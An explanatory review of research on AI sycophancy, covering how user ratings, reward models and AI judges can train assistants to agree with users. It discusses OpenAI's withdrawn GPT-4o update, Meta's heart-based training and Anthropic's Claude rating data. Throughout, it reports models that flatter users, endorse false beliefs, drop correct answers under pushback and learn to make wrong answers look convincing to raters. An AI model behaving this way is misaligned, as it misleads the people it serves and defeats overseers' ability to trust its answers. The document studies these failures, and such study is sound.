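Someone who sincerely wants the truth may still rate an agreeable assistant highly because they think it is telling the truth. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the sycophantic assistant as objective, fair or honest about as often as the non-sycophantic one. Rathje and colleagues' participants also saw validation as unbiased. If people misjudge what is true in this way, asking them to value honesty more wouldn't change their ratings much.

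Other people seem to know what they are choosing. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, those who picked the challenging assistant were more likely than those who picked the sycophantic one to say that their choice gave the most objective advice. Some people therefore value objectivity enough to choose an assistant for it, while others want to feel understood. Both groups could sincerely say that truthfulness matters to them. Saying so in a survey is also easy, but during a conversation the same person has to weigh truthfulness against the discomfort of being challenged.

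The survey and the conversations involved different people and different questions, so it is also hard to measure how far people's ratings differ from what they say they want. A better test would ask people how much they value correction, let them talk to an assistant that corrects a real mistake, and then ask them to rate it. Ratings from users of commercial products are similarly limited because they rarely come with a record of what the user wanted.

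### When the facts have an answer

In the study closest to correct but unwelcome facts, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines before and after checking them with a chatbot. The headlines were a mix of true and false, from both the left and the right. The researchers slanted each chatbot left or right by telling it to reflect that side's views and limiting its web searches to that side's outlets, such as The Guardian or Fox News. In one experiment, people used both chatbots, and in the other they chose between them.

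The checks raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones, even when the chatbot was on the other side politically. The chatbot's perceived politics made no difference to how much trust in false headlines fell. But trust in true headlines that were politically distant from the reader, which are the best examples here of unwelcome facts, rose less when the chatbot also seemed politically distant.

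This is good evidence that people don't generally refuse to accept unwelcome facts from an AI. It fits the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which most students who were confidently wrong about a puzzle deferred to an assistant that was right. But participants rated each headline again straight after seeing the chatbot's verdict, and some may have changed their rating because they felt the researchers expected it. Participants also followed the chatbots when these were wrong or inconclusive, so their willingness to accept corrections doesn't show that they could tell which ones were right.

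More importantly for preference labels, trusting the headline is different from rating the chatbot. Someone could accept that a flattering story about their party is false and still rate the chatbot poorly for saying so. People's beliefs and ratings could also have differed in the death penalty experiments.

A puzzle experiment shows why people might rate an assistant highly even though it failed to help them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8-10-12 from an assistant told to confirm their guess, or 2-8-14 from one told to challenge it.

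Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guess allows only a tenth as many sets as the real rule. If the assistant picked examples at random, any set that fits both would be ten times as likely under the guess, so one such example should make a person who was undecided between the two about 91% sure of the guess. This reasoning is sound for random examples, but if the assistant picks examples to fit what the person said, the person grows more confident without getting any closer to the answer, and might well think the assistant is being helpful.

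In Batista and Griffiths's study, 29.5% of people who got random examples found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1. The ordinary version also raised people's confidence about as much as a version instructed to be sycophantic. The study did not measure how people rated the assistant. Only 1.8% of people who got confirming examples failed to give a final confidence rating, compared with 16.1% of those who got random examples. This is weak evidence that people found the confirming examples more pleasant, as people might also have left because the random examples were confusing.

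Sycophancy can hurt practical work too. According to Naveed and Fain, Bo and colleagues' *Invisible Saboteurs* (2026) found that sycophantic help could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. If novices don't notice the harm, they have no reason to lower their ratings. When money or a working program is at stake, people may eventually find out that the agreeable answer was wrong, but a rating taken right after the conversation is too early to reflect that.

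On questions with a known answer, there is evidence that people often accept corrections and that agreement can mislead them without their noticing. There is much less evidence on how they rate an assistant that corrects them. People may also choose an assistant by a different standard than they use to judge a claim, so they may believe a chatbot from the other political side and still prefer to ask one from their own. He and colleagues mention preliminary research by Renault, Mosleh and Rand in which Republicans on the social network X tended to pick Grok, a chatbot configured to give conservative answers, over the more neutral Perplexity for fact-checks.

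## What feedback from deployed assistants shows

Researchers asked the people in these experiments to rate assistants. People who use ChatGPT or Claude choose whether to rate an answer, and the answer often matters to them personally. But the companies that collect these ratings rarely know whether the answer was correct.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

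OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains model updates with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the final model. The changes in the April update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, as well as an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

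Before the release, offline tests, which don't involve live users, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but according to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

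*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a clearer warning. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the article, and three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged the problem.

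ChatGPT's most vocal users complained as soon as the update came out. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". These complaints don't necessarily contradict the A/B tests, because people who complain in public are a small group and may have noticed a pattern that is harder to see in a single answer. The complaints also fit Rehani and colleagues' finding that people who saw more obsequiousness in a chatbot tended to view it unfavourably.

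### How much the ratings were to blame

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account on May 2 described a combination of causes. Each change to the model had looked beneficial, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. Memory had also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

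An example with invented numbers shows how an added signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing reply, and users' ratings score it 2 points below. If users' ratings get 20% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.4 points. If they get 40%, it trails by 0.2. Users' preferences are the same in both cases, so a model can become sycophantic without users becoming more biased.

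According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That is evidence that the ratings were to blame, but none of these accounts compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal. The restored version, from March, was also sycophantic, so the thumbs signal in the April update can't fully explain the problem. OpenAI may already have been using ratings in some form, since its first account describes them as an ordinary part of training.

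The A/B tests are also weak evidence that people wanted flattery. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. But engineers had also been trying to improve its memory and its science and coding abilities, and users may have preferred it for those reasons.

### Training a model to earn hearts

Meta has published a more controlled comparison, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a user would add a heart to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

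| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies (approximate) | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' choices. It fell as the weight on users' heart reactions rose, so users' reactions and experts' judgements conflicted here. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also learned to say goodbye too often, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation.

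Han and colleagues did not test for sycophancy, but they found that the reward model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped. A refusal need not contradict the user's beliefs, but this does show that users' reactions can count against an appropriate reply they don't want. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, although people did give hearts to factual answers they thought were correct. The team considered the reward model useful mainly for improving tone and style.

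The team labelled every reply 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't, so a correction that someone read, believed and acted on without reacting got the same label as a bad answer.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) gives less detail. It says the company has "changed how we use feedback" and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but it doesn't give weights or describe filters. OpenAI also considers whether people return to ChatGPT. That may not protect against sycophancy, since users of the withdrawn update were also more likely to return. In Han and colleagues' data, people who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to still use Meta AI in their second week.

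People do sometimes return to an assistant because its answers are good. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found a return rate of 62.3% for reports that an AI grader judged to be high quality, compared with 54.7% for low-quality ones. Researchers looking for papers can check a report by following its links, but relationship advice is harder to check.

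OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less validating, and some users said it felt colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. If people return less often to a less validating assistant, a company that measures success by return visits still has a reason to make it more agreeable.

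### Approval of flagged Claude conversations

The largest published analysis of product ratings concerns Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. They call this disempowerment potential. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

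- Reality distortion, such as confirming a user's false belief.
- Value judgement distortion, such as ruling on whether the user is a good person.
- Action distortion, such as deciding for the user what to do about a relationship.

The team applied these grades to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a thumbs-up rate above this average, and the team found the same pattern across subject areas.

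Reality distortion is the most relevant of the three scales to unwelcome answers, because it most often took the form of sycophantic validation. The other two scales can flag replies that contain nothing false. In an example from a related test, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to eat, rest briefly and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives similar advice but leaves the decision to the user. The team's grader counted only the first as disempowering, although the user had a good reason to prefer it.

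Even for reality distortion, the result doesn't show that people rate answers lower for correcting them. The baseline covers all rated conversations, most of which probably contained no false belief to correct. Suppose 85% of users approved when Claude confirmed a false belief and 84% approved when it corrected one. Both rates would be above the 79.8% baseline, but users would have approved of corrections only one percentage point less often than confirmations.

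Timing could also explain part of the gap. Approval averaged about 77% from October 2024 to April 2025 and about 83% after that, while flagged conversations became more common. If flagged conversations were twice as common in the later period, this alone would put their approval rate about one percentage point above the baseline. Grading errors add uncertainty. The grader was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but a one-level error can turn a mild conversation into a flagged one.

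The team also looked for signs that the potential harm had happened. Ratings fell well below the baseline when people seemed to have made value judgements or acted in ways that weren't true to themselves. They stayed above it when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs and, according to Anthropic's summary, acted on them.

This contrast is partly built into the method. The signs of distorted actions and judgements often included regret, such as "I should have listened to my intuition", and people who say that will probably leave a bad rating. The signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which would usually go with a good rating. People with false beliefs still matter for training, because their thumbs-up would reward misleading answers. Someone who follows advice to take antibiotics for a cold and gets better a week later may even credit the advice for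 the recovery.

Users' preference for flagged conversations did not clearly carry over to the reward model that Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested. They used best-of-N sampling with a standard Anthropic reward model and up to 32 answers per prompt, on 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. This did not change the share of such replies much. Anthropic trains such models to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may partly offset the preference seen in users' thumbs-up ratings.

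### Who leaves a rating

Few users rate the answers they get. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an in-house coding assistant, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In the scientific research tools, people rated fewer than 2% of reports. Even millions of ratings may therefore come from an unusual minority of users.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) argues that people leave feedback far more often because something broke than because they were delighted. It cites one deployed system where raw feedback implied that 34% of answers were good, when the true figure was 83%. To produce that gap, a bad answer would have to be about nine and a half times as likely as a good one to get a rating.

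Claude's ratings, by contrast, were four-fifths positive, so product feedback doesn't always lean towards complaints. The way people give feedback may matter. In the logged chats studied in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), users' later messages often contained negative feedback and rarely praise. People may type a complaint because they want a better answer, and click a thumbs-up when they have what they need. Anthropic thinks its ratings probably over-represent both very good and very bad conversations.

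Differences in who leaves a rating can make corrections look less popular than endorsements, even when people are equally satisfied with both. Suppose 1,000 people with colds hear that antibiotics won't help, and another 1,000 hear that their plan is good. In each group, 800 are satisfied and 200 aren't. Dissatisfied people leave a thumbs-down 2% of the time in both groups. Satisfied people leave a thumbs-up 2% of the time after the endorsement, but only 1% of the time after the correction, because it was useful but not pleasant. The endorsement gets 16 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 80%. The correction gets 8 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, or 67%. Corrections could also look more popular than they are, if people who resent being corrected close the app without leaving a rating.

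Post-stratification, a standard remedy, sorts conversations into groups, estimates quality within each group and weights the groups by their true sizes. This helps if, for example, coding questions get more ratings than medical ones, but not if people who rate differ from those who don't within the same group, as in the antibiotics example. Another approach infers satisfaction from what people write next, which *Reading Between the Lines* could do for about 67% of conversations. That covers many more people, but a user who is pleased with a misleading answer will still sound satisfied.

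### The reply that users didn't see

A thumbs-down on a correction doesn't reveal how the same person would have rated an agreeing reply of the same length and quality.

Han and colleagues tested whether ratings of single answers could train a useful reward model. They took pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it good or bad according to whether the rater had chosen it. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at predicting raters' choices than one trained on full pairs. But the original raters had seen both answers before choosing, so the labels still reflected a comparison. People who click thumbs up or down in an app usually see only one answer.

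A/B tests partly solve this problem, because a company can assign similar groups of people to different versions of an assistant. But the versions usually differ in many ways, as OpenAI's did. To measure how much users lower their ratings when they are corrected, a company would have to change only how the assistant responds to false beliefs, then compare ratings from conversations in which users held a false belief.

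## How biased ratings change a trained model

Raters who lean towards agreement often do so by only a few percentage points. They might choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time and the correction 45% of the time. Developers train an assistant to earn high scores, not to copy that split, so a small difference in score can become a large difference in behaviour.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens, assuming unlimited labels, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that finds the best possible solution. Real training meets none of these assumptions, so their results are a better guide to the direction of the change than to its exact size.

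### From raters' choices to a reward tilt

Some of the replies an assistant could give the user with a cold endorse antibiotics, and others correct the mistake. The reward tilt on this prompt is the average score of the agreeing replies minus the average score of the correcting ones, with each reply weighted by how often the assistant would produce it.

Choices between two agreeing replies only show which is the better way to agree, so the comparison between the two groups has to come from mixed pairs. Shapira and colleagues therefore define a bias statistic on mixed pairs alone:

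B = the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all mixed pairs

Here P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing reply in a particular pair, so each logarithm is the difference between the two replies' Bradley-Terry scores.

The tilt equals B if some set of scores reproduces the raters' choices exactly. A reward model that minimizes its training penalty must then match those choices, because any mismatch would add to the penalty. So in every mixed pair, the agreeing reply's score minus the correction's score equals ln(P / (1 − P)). Averaged over all mixed pairs, the score differences give the tilt and the logarithms give B. For example, the tilt is 0.20 if agreeing replies win 55% of the time in every mixed pair, and −0.20 if they win 45% of the time.

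B measures a preference for whatever the user believes, not for one side of a debate. B could be positive both for a user who thinks antibiotics cure colds and for one who thinks antibiotics never cure anything. Collecting prompts from both sides therefore doesn't remove the bias. Checking whether raters agree may not help either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that when a bias comes from working conditions that raters share, they may all make the same mistake and so agree.

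### From the tilt to the assistant's behaviour

The next stage of training moves the assistant towards high-scoring replies while keeping it fairly close to where it started. The training looks for the model that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number β sets the optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the further the model can move in pursuit of reward. This problem has an exact solution:

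new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

where r is the reply's score and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised picture, training only changes how often the model gives each of the replies it could already produce. If one reply scores 0.20 higher than another, then at β = 5 it becomes e^1, or about 2.7, times as likely relative to the other as it was before.

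The effect on agreement is easiest to see if all agreeing replies have the same score and so do all corrections. Then

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × tilt)

Suppose the assistant originally endorsed antibiotics 30% of the time, or odds of 0.43. A tilt of 0.20 with β = 5 raises the odds to 1.17, so the assistant now endorses antibiotics 54% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

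| Optimisation pressure (β) | Agreed 30% of the time; agreeing replies win 55% | Agreed 2% of the time; agreeing replies win 55% | Agreed 30% of the time; agreeing replies win 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 2% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 2% | 26% |
| 5 | 54% | 5% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 13% | 5% |
| 20 | 96% | 53% | 1% |

The 55% in this example happens to match the rate at which Arena's voters chose the answer that agreed inappropriately. Optimisation amplifies any bias in the scores, so the same training makes an assistant less sycophantic if raters lean slightly the other way, as the last column shows.

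A model that almost never agrees with the falsehood changes much less at moderate pressure. Shapira and colleagues' general formula for the change in agreement includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the starting rate of agreement. This factor is 0.21 for a model that starts at 30%, but only about 0.02 for one that starts at 2%, because the second model gives so few agreeing replies for training to make more common. They conclude that a model that is very likely to state the facts, whatever the user thinks, is effectively safe from amplification.

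This protection seems to have limits, since in the table the second model agrees more than half the time at β = 20. Its odds of agreeing grow by the same factor as the first model's, but from a much lower start. Still, rater bias should do the most damage on questions the assistant answers inconsistently. Raters may often be unsure about the same questions.

Best-of-N sampling, which generates several drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one, has a similar effect without further training. If every agreeing reply scored even slightly above every correction, the method would keep an agreeing reply whenever the drafts included one. An assistant that agreed in 30% of single drafts would then agree in 76% of final answers chosen from four drafts (1 − 0.7⁴). In practice, the scores of the two groups overlap, which makes the effect smaller.

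### Why counting votes isn't enough

Raters can choose agreement in most mixed pairs and still produce a reward model that favours correction, because B averages the log odds, and a few lopsided pairs can outweigh many close ones.

Suppose 90% of the agreeing replies mildly endorse the plan to ask a doctor for antibiotics, and each beats a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% tell the user to take a friend's leftover pills, and each wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of mixed pairs overall. But the mild replies have a lead of 0.41 and the dangerous ones a lead of −4.60, so B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, which favours correction. Conversely, if a few corrections are so rude that nearly everyone rejects them, the tilt can favour agreement even though raters usually choose the correction.

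The sign of the tilt determines whether agreement rises or falls only under light optimisation. In the example with the leftover pills, the tilt is negative, and very light pressure slightly reduces agreement. But under stronger pressure, at β = 5, agreement rises from 30% to 75%, because training has almost eliminated the dangerous replies and the mild endorsements that remain score higher than the corrections.

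Shapira and colleagues give an example of the opposite effect, in which a few corrections score far above every other reply. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, and corrections score 0 except for one in twenty that scores 3. At β = 0.5, agreement rises from 30% to 38%. At β = 5, it almost disappears because the model mostly gives the corrections that score 3. Under strong pressure, the rate of agreement depends more on the scores of the best corrections than on the average correction's score.

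The equality between B and the tilt also fails if no set of scores fits the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing replies and two corrections. Raters prefer the first correction to the second 94% of the time, the second correction to one of the agreeing replies 64% of the time, and that agreeing reply to the first correction 98% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can fit them. In this case B is +0.32, but the best-fitting reward model has a tilt of −0.07.

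Such reversals happen only when the errors are fairly large. Shapira and colleagues prove that the tilt must be positive if B is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. For example, when all real and predicted win rates lie between 20% and 80%, a B of 0.20 guarantees a positive tilt if the predictions are off by less than about 3 percentage points on average.

### How often real reward models favour agreement

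Shapira and colleagues tested how common a positive tilt is, using trivia questions and questions that invite misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, such as that muscle can turn into fat, and in others the user challenges an answer the assistant has already given. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies.

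The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

So on most prompts, these reward models favoured the correction. Average sycophancy could fall while sycophancy rose on many prompts. Suppose the tilt is 0.20 on 35% of prompts and −0.20 on the rest, and the assistant starts by agreeing 30% of the time on every prompt. At β = 5, agreement rises to 54% on the first group and falls to 14% on the second. The overall rate drops slightly, to 28%, but users with questions in the first group are much worse off.

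The 30 to 40% figure is uncertain for several reasons. The instructions to support the user may have made those replies more encouraging as well as more agreeable, and the team didn't match the two groups for length or tone. Some prompts also have no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. In another prompt template, the user suggests the correct answer. If prompts from that template counted towards the total, some of the tilt towards agreement was justified.

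The team then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by the sign of the tilt, had a different model draft replies, and used best-of-N sampling to choose among them. As N grew, the chosen replies agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative one. The model also agreed more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

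This is good evidence for the link between scores and behaviour, though not a very demanding test, because the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the replies. It provides little evidence about the link between raters and scores. Nobody asked human raters to judge these replies, so the tilt could have come from their preferences or from errors in the reward models.

### The reward model behind Claude 2

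In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. Claude 2 is long out of date, but few other studies of a commercial assistant's reward model have been published.

The team used the 266 misconceptions to compare persuasive replies that agreed with the misconception against corrections with and without an explanation. The reward model scored the agreeing reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

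Both kinds of correction contradicted the user, so a bias against contradiction can't explain the difference in their scores. The reward model probably gave bare corrections low scores largely because they were short and unhelpful. The replies that agreed with the user were also unusually persuasive, as in the test with crowdworkers.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy:

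- Feedback sycophancy: giving kinder feedback on work the user likes.
- Answer sycophancy: changing a factual answer to suit the user's opinion.
- Mimicry sycophancy: repeating a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong author of a poem.

Choosing the best of up to 32 drafts from an earlier Claude model reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy, but feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

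Mimicry therefore moved in opposite directions under the two methods. This is compatible with the theory, because the starting models and the prompts differed, and both affect the tilt. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed. But as Sharma and colleagues argue, a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, and the one used here did not.

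In another of their experiments, they told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 replies for each misconception and had the reward model choose one. This made the replies less sycophantic overall, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the chosen replies still endorsed the falsehood. A reward model that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%, presumably the cases in which no reply was truthful. So when a truthful reply was available, the reward model still chose one that endorsed the falsehood about two-thirds of the time.

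In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) found a clearer increase with an open reward model trained on human and AI-generated preferences. They asked a chatbot for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem. The more drafts the reward model had to choose from, the more the feedback followed the user's opinion. This trend disappeared when they subtracted a sycophancy score from the reward.

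### Training on the judgement of raters who miss errors

A similar problem can arise when raters don't know enough to judge an answer, even if nobody wants flattery. If they approve whatever looks correct, training favours convincing wrong answers, even if these were rare at first.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training on human ratings changes a model's answers to questions about long passages and to programming problems. People with limited time judged answers from before and after training. They approved more of the trained model's answers, but those answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems.

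One of the reward models for the reading questions was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and training against it also increased approval without much increase in correctness. The programming result is less direct evidence about human ratings, because programs were rewarded for passing two simple tests as a stand-in for those ratings. The tests were much like those people in a pilot study had written for themselves. The models were also small and are now old.

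This result suggests that errors in ratings can grow over time. If a developer collects new labels on a trained model's answers, raters may miss more mistakes than they did in the first round, and the next reward model will learn from those labels. The result doesn't show that raters dislike unwelcome answers, because the people in the study had no stake in the questions and had a financial incentive to judge correctly.

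### Bias added by reward models and AI judges

A trained model can become sycophantic even when human raters have little or no bias. One possible reason is that reward models exaggerate patterns in their training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had an AI rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness. They compared people's choices with those of four reward models on 100 pairs of answers for each feature.

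The reward models often gave higher scores to answers with features that people disliked. They scored the longer answer higher about 60% of the time, while people chose it 34% of the time. For the answer with more jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 21%. Across the five features the team studied, the average correlation between a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

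Sycophancy was an exception, as the reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, or slightly less often. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, only the chosen answer was sycophantic in 2.7% of pairs, and only the rejected one was in 3.0%, so the labels did little to train the models to favour sycophancy. The test pairs mostly concerned opinions, such as whether modern art is lazy, and the sycophancy could include praise for the user's question, so the results don't show how the reward models would treat agreement with a false claim about antibiotics.

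Three commercial AI models used as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. On this evidence, replacing people with AI judges could make the bias worse.

The instructions to an AI judge also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They had an AI write two grading guides for each value, one emphasising it and one favouring its opposite. Their prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the guide for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

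The team then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the judges' scores. The table shows the average rate of inappropriate agreement after 1,000 training steps.

| Grading guide | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasised the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Favoured the opposite | 36.93% |

The gap between the emphasised and opposite guides was 2.95 percentage points. It grew with training, as the theory predicts, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values.

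This is solid evidence that a judge's preferences can carry over into a model, but the effect was small even though the team had looked for values likely to produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. They didn't train a model on the human labels they had analysed, so this experiment can't show how much sycophancy those labels would cause.

### Agreement learned without biased ratings

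*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a more surprising cause of sycophancy. The team studied OLMo 3, an open model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of chosen and rejected answers directly, without a separate reward model. They asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, pushed back, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it.

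The preferences in the data didn't come from human raters. In nearly half of the pairs of answers, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model of the same family. In most of the others, an AI judge picked the winner. The team also found no examples in the data of a model giving in to a user who was wrong.

The sycophancy seems to have come from the models that wrote the answers. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when challenged. Training only on pairs of their answers produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that training favoured the small model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. They also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of models. The ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models in each pair explained about three-quarters of the variation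 in the trained models' sycophancy.

The theory of Shapira and colleagues is limited because it calculates the tilt on each prompt from choices made on that prompt, while a real model also generalises from one prompt to another. Suppose raters on Arena prefer a more capable model's answers because they are clearer, and that model is also more sycophantic. A new assistant trained on those votes might pick up both traits, even if the raters chose the correction in every mixed pair they saw.

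The size of this effect depends on the data. In another open model, Tülu 3, sycophancy fell slightly during the official DPO stage, which used an AI judge to choose among answers from many models. It more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the same large and small models. Using answers from many models may therefore reduce the influence of any one model's habits.

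Some sycophancy also appears before preference training starts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five families. These included base models, which have only learned to predict text, and versions from later training stages. The researchers gave each version multiple-choice questions and measured how much a user's claim changed the probabilities of its answers.

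Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. After later training, the models ranked the claims the same way as their base models in 196 of 200 comparisons. An assistant might therefore lean towards agreeing with a user who says "I think antibiotics cure colds" partly because it has learned from ordinary text that people's claims are often informative.

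The tendency to give way in conversation, by contrast, began to increase with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, before any training on preference labels. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that the team could test mostly kept their correct answers, while every later version dropped them more often. DPO then reduced the behaviour in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

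Earlier studies disagreed about where sycophancy comes from. For example, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found that base models generally gave in much less than later versions, and attributed most of the problem to later training. Yao and colleagues argue that the studies disagreed partly because some measured deference to a claim in the prompt and others measured giving way to an objection. Yao and colleagues' results come mainly from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

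Yao and colleagues also found that later training made models much surer of their answers. A claim in the prompt shifted the log-odds by a similar amount whether the model was sure or unsure, but it changed the answer only if the shift was larger than the model's initial preference for that answer. A model can therefore change its answer less often while giving the user's opinion just as much weight. This confidence also makes it harder for a user to correct the model when it is wrong.

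## How the bias could change public rankings of AI models

Biased votes could also affect public rankings, which developers take seriously. In 2026, the ranking site Arena, once called LMArena, reported more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

The bias affects rankings only when some models correct users more often than others do, because a ranking compares models with each other. If every model became more agreeable at the same rate, no model's rank would change, even if voters strongly preferred agreement.

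### How votes become scores

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site fits its Bradley-Terry scores only to votes that people cast before seeing the models' names. It shows new and leading models more often than others, so it gives less weight to frequent pairings.

Arena reports these scores in Elo-like points. If only two models competed, the lead would be

lead in points = 400 × ln(P / (1 − P)) / ln 10

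Here P is the leader's share of wins. A 55% share gives a lead of 35 points, and a 75% share gives 191. When two models are nearly even, each extra percentage point of wins adds about 7 points to the lead.

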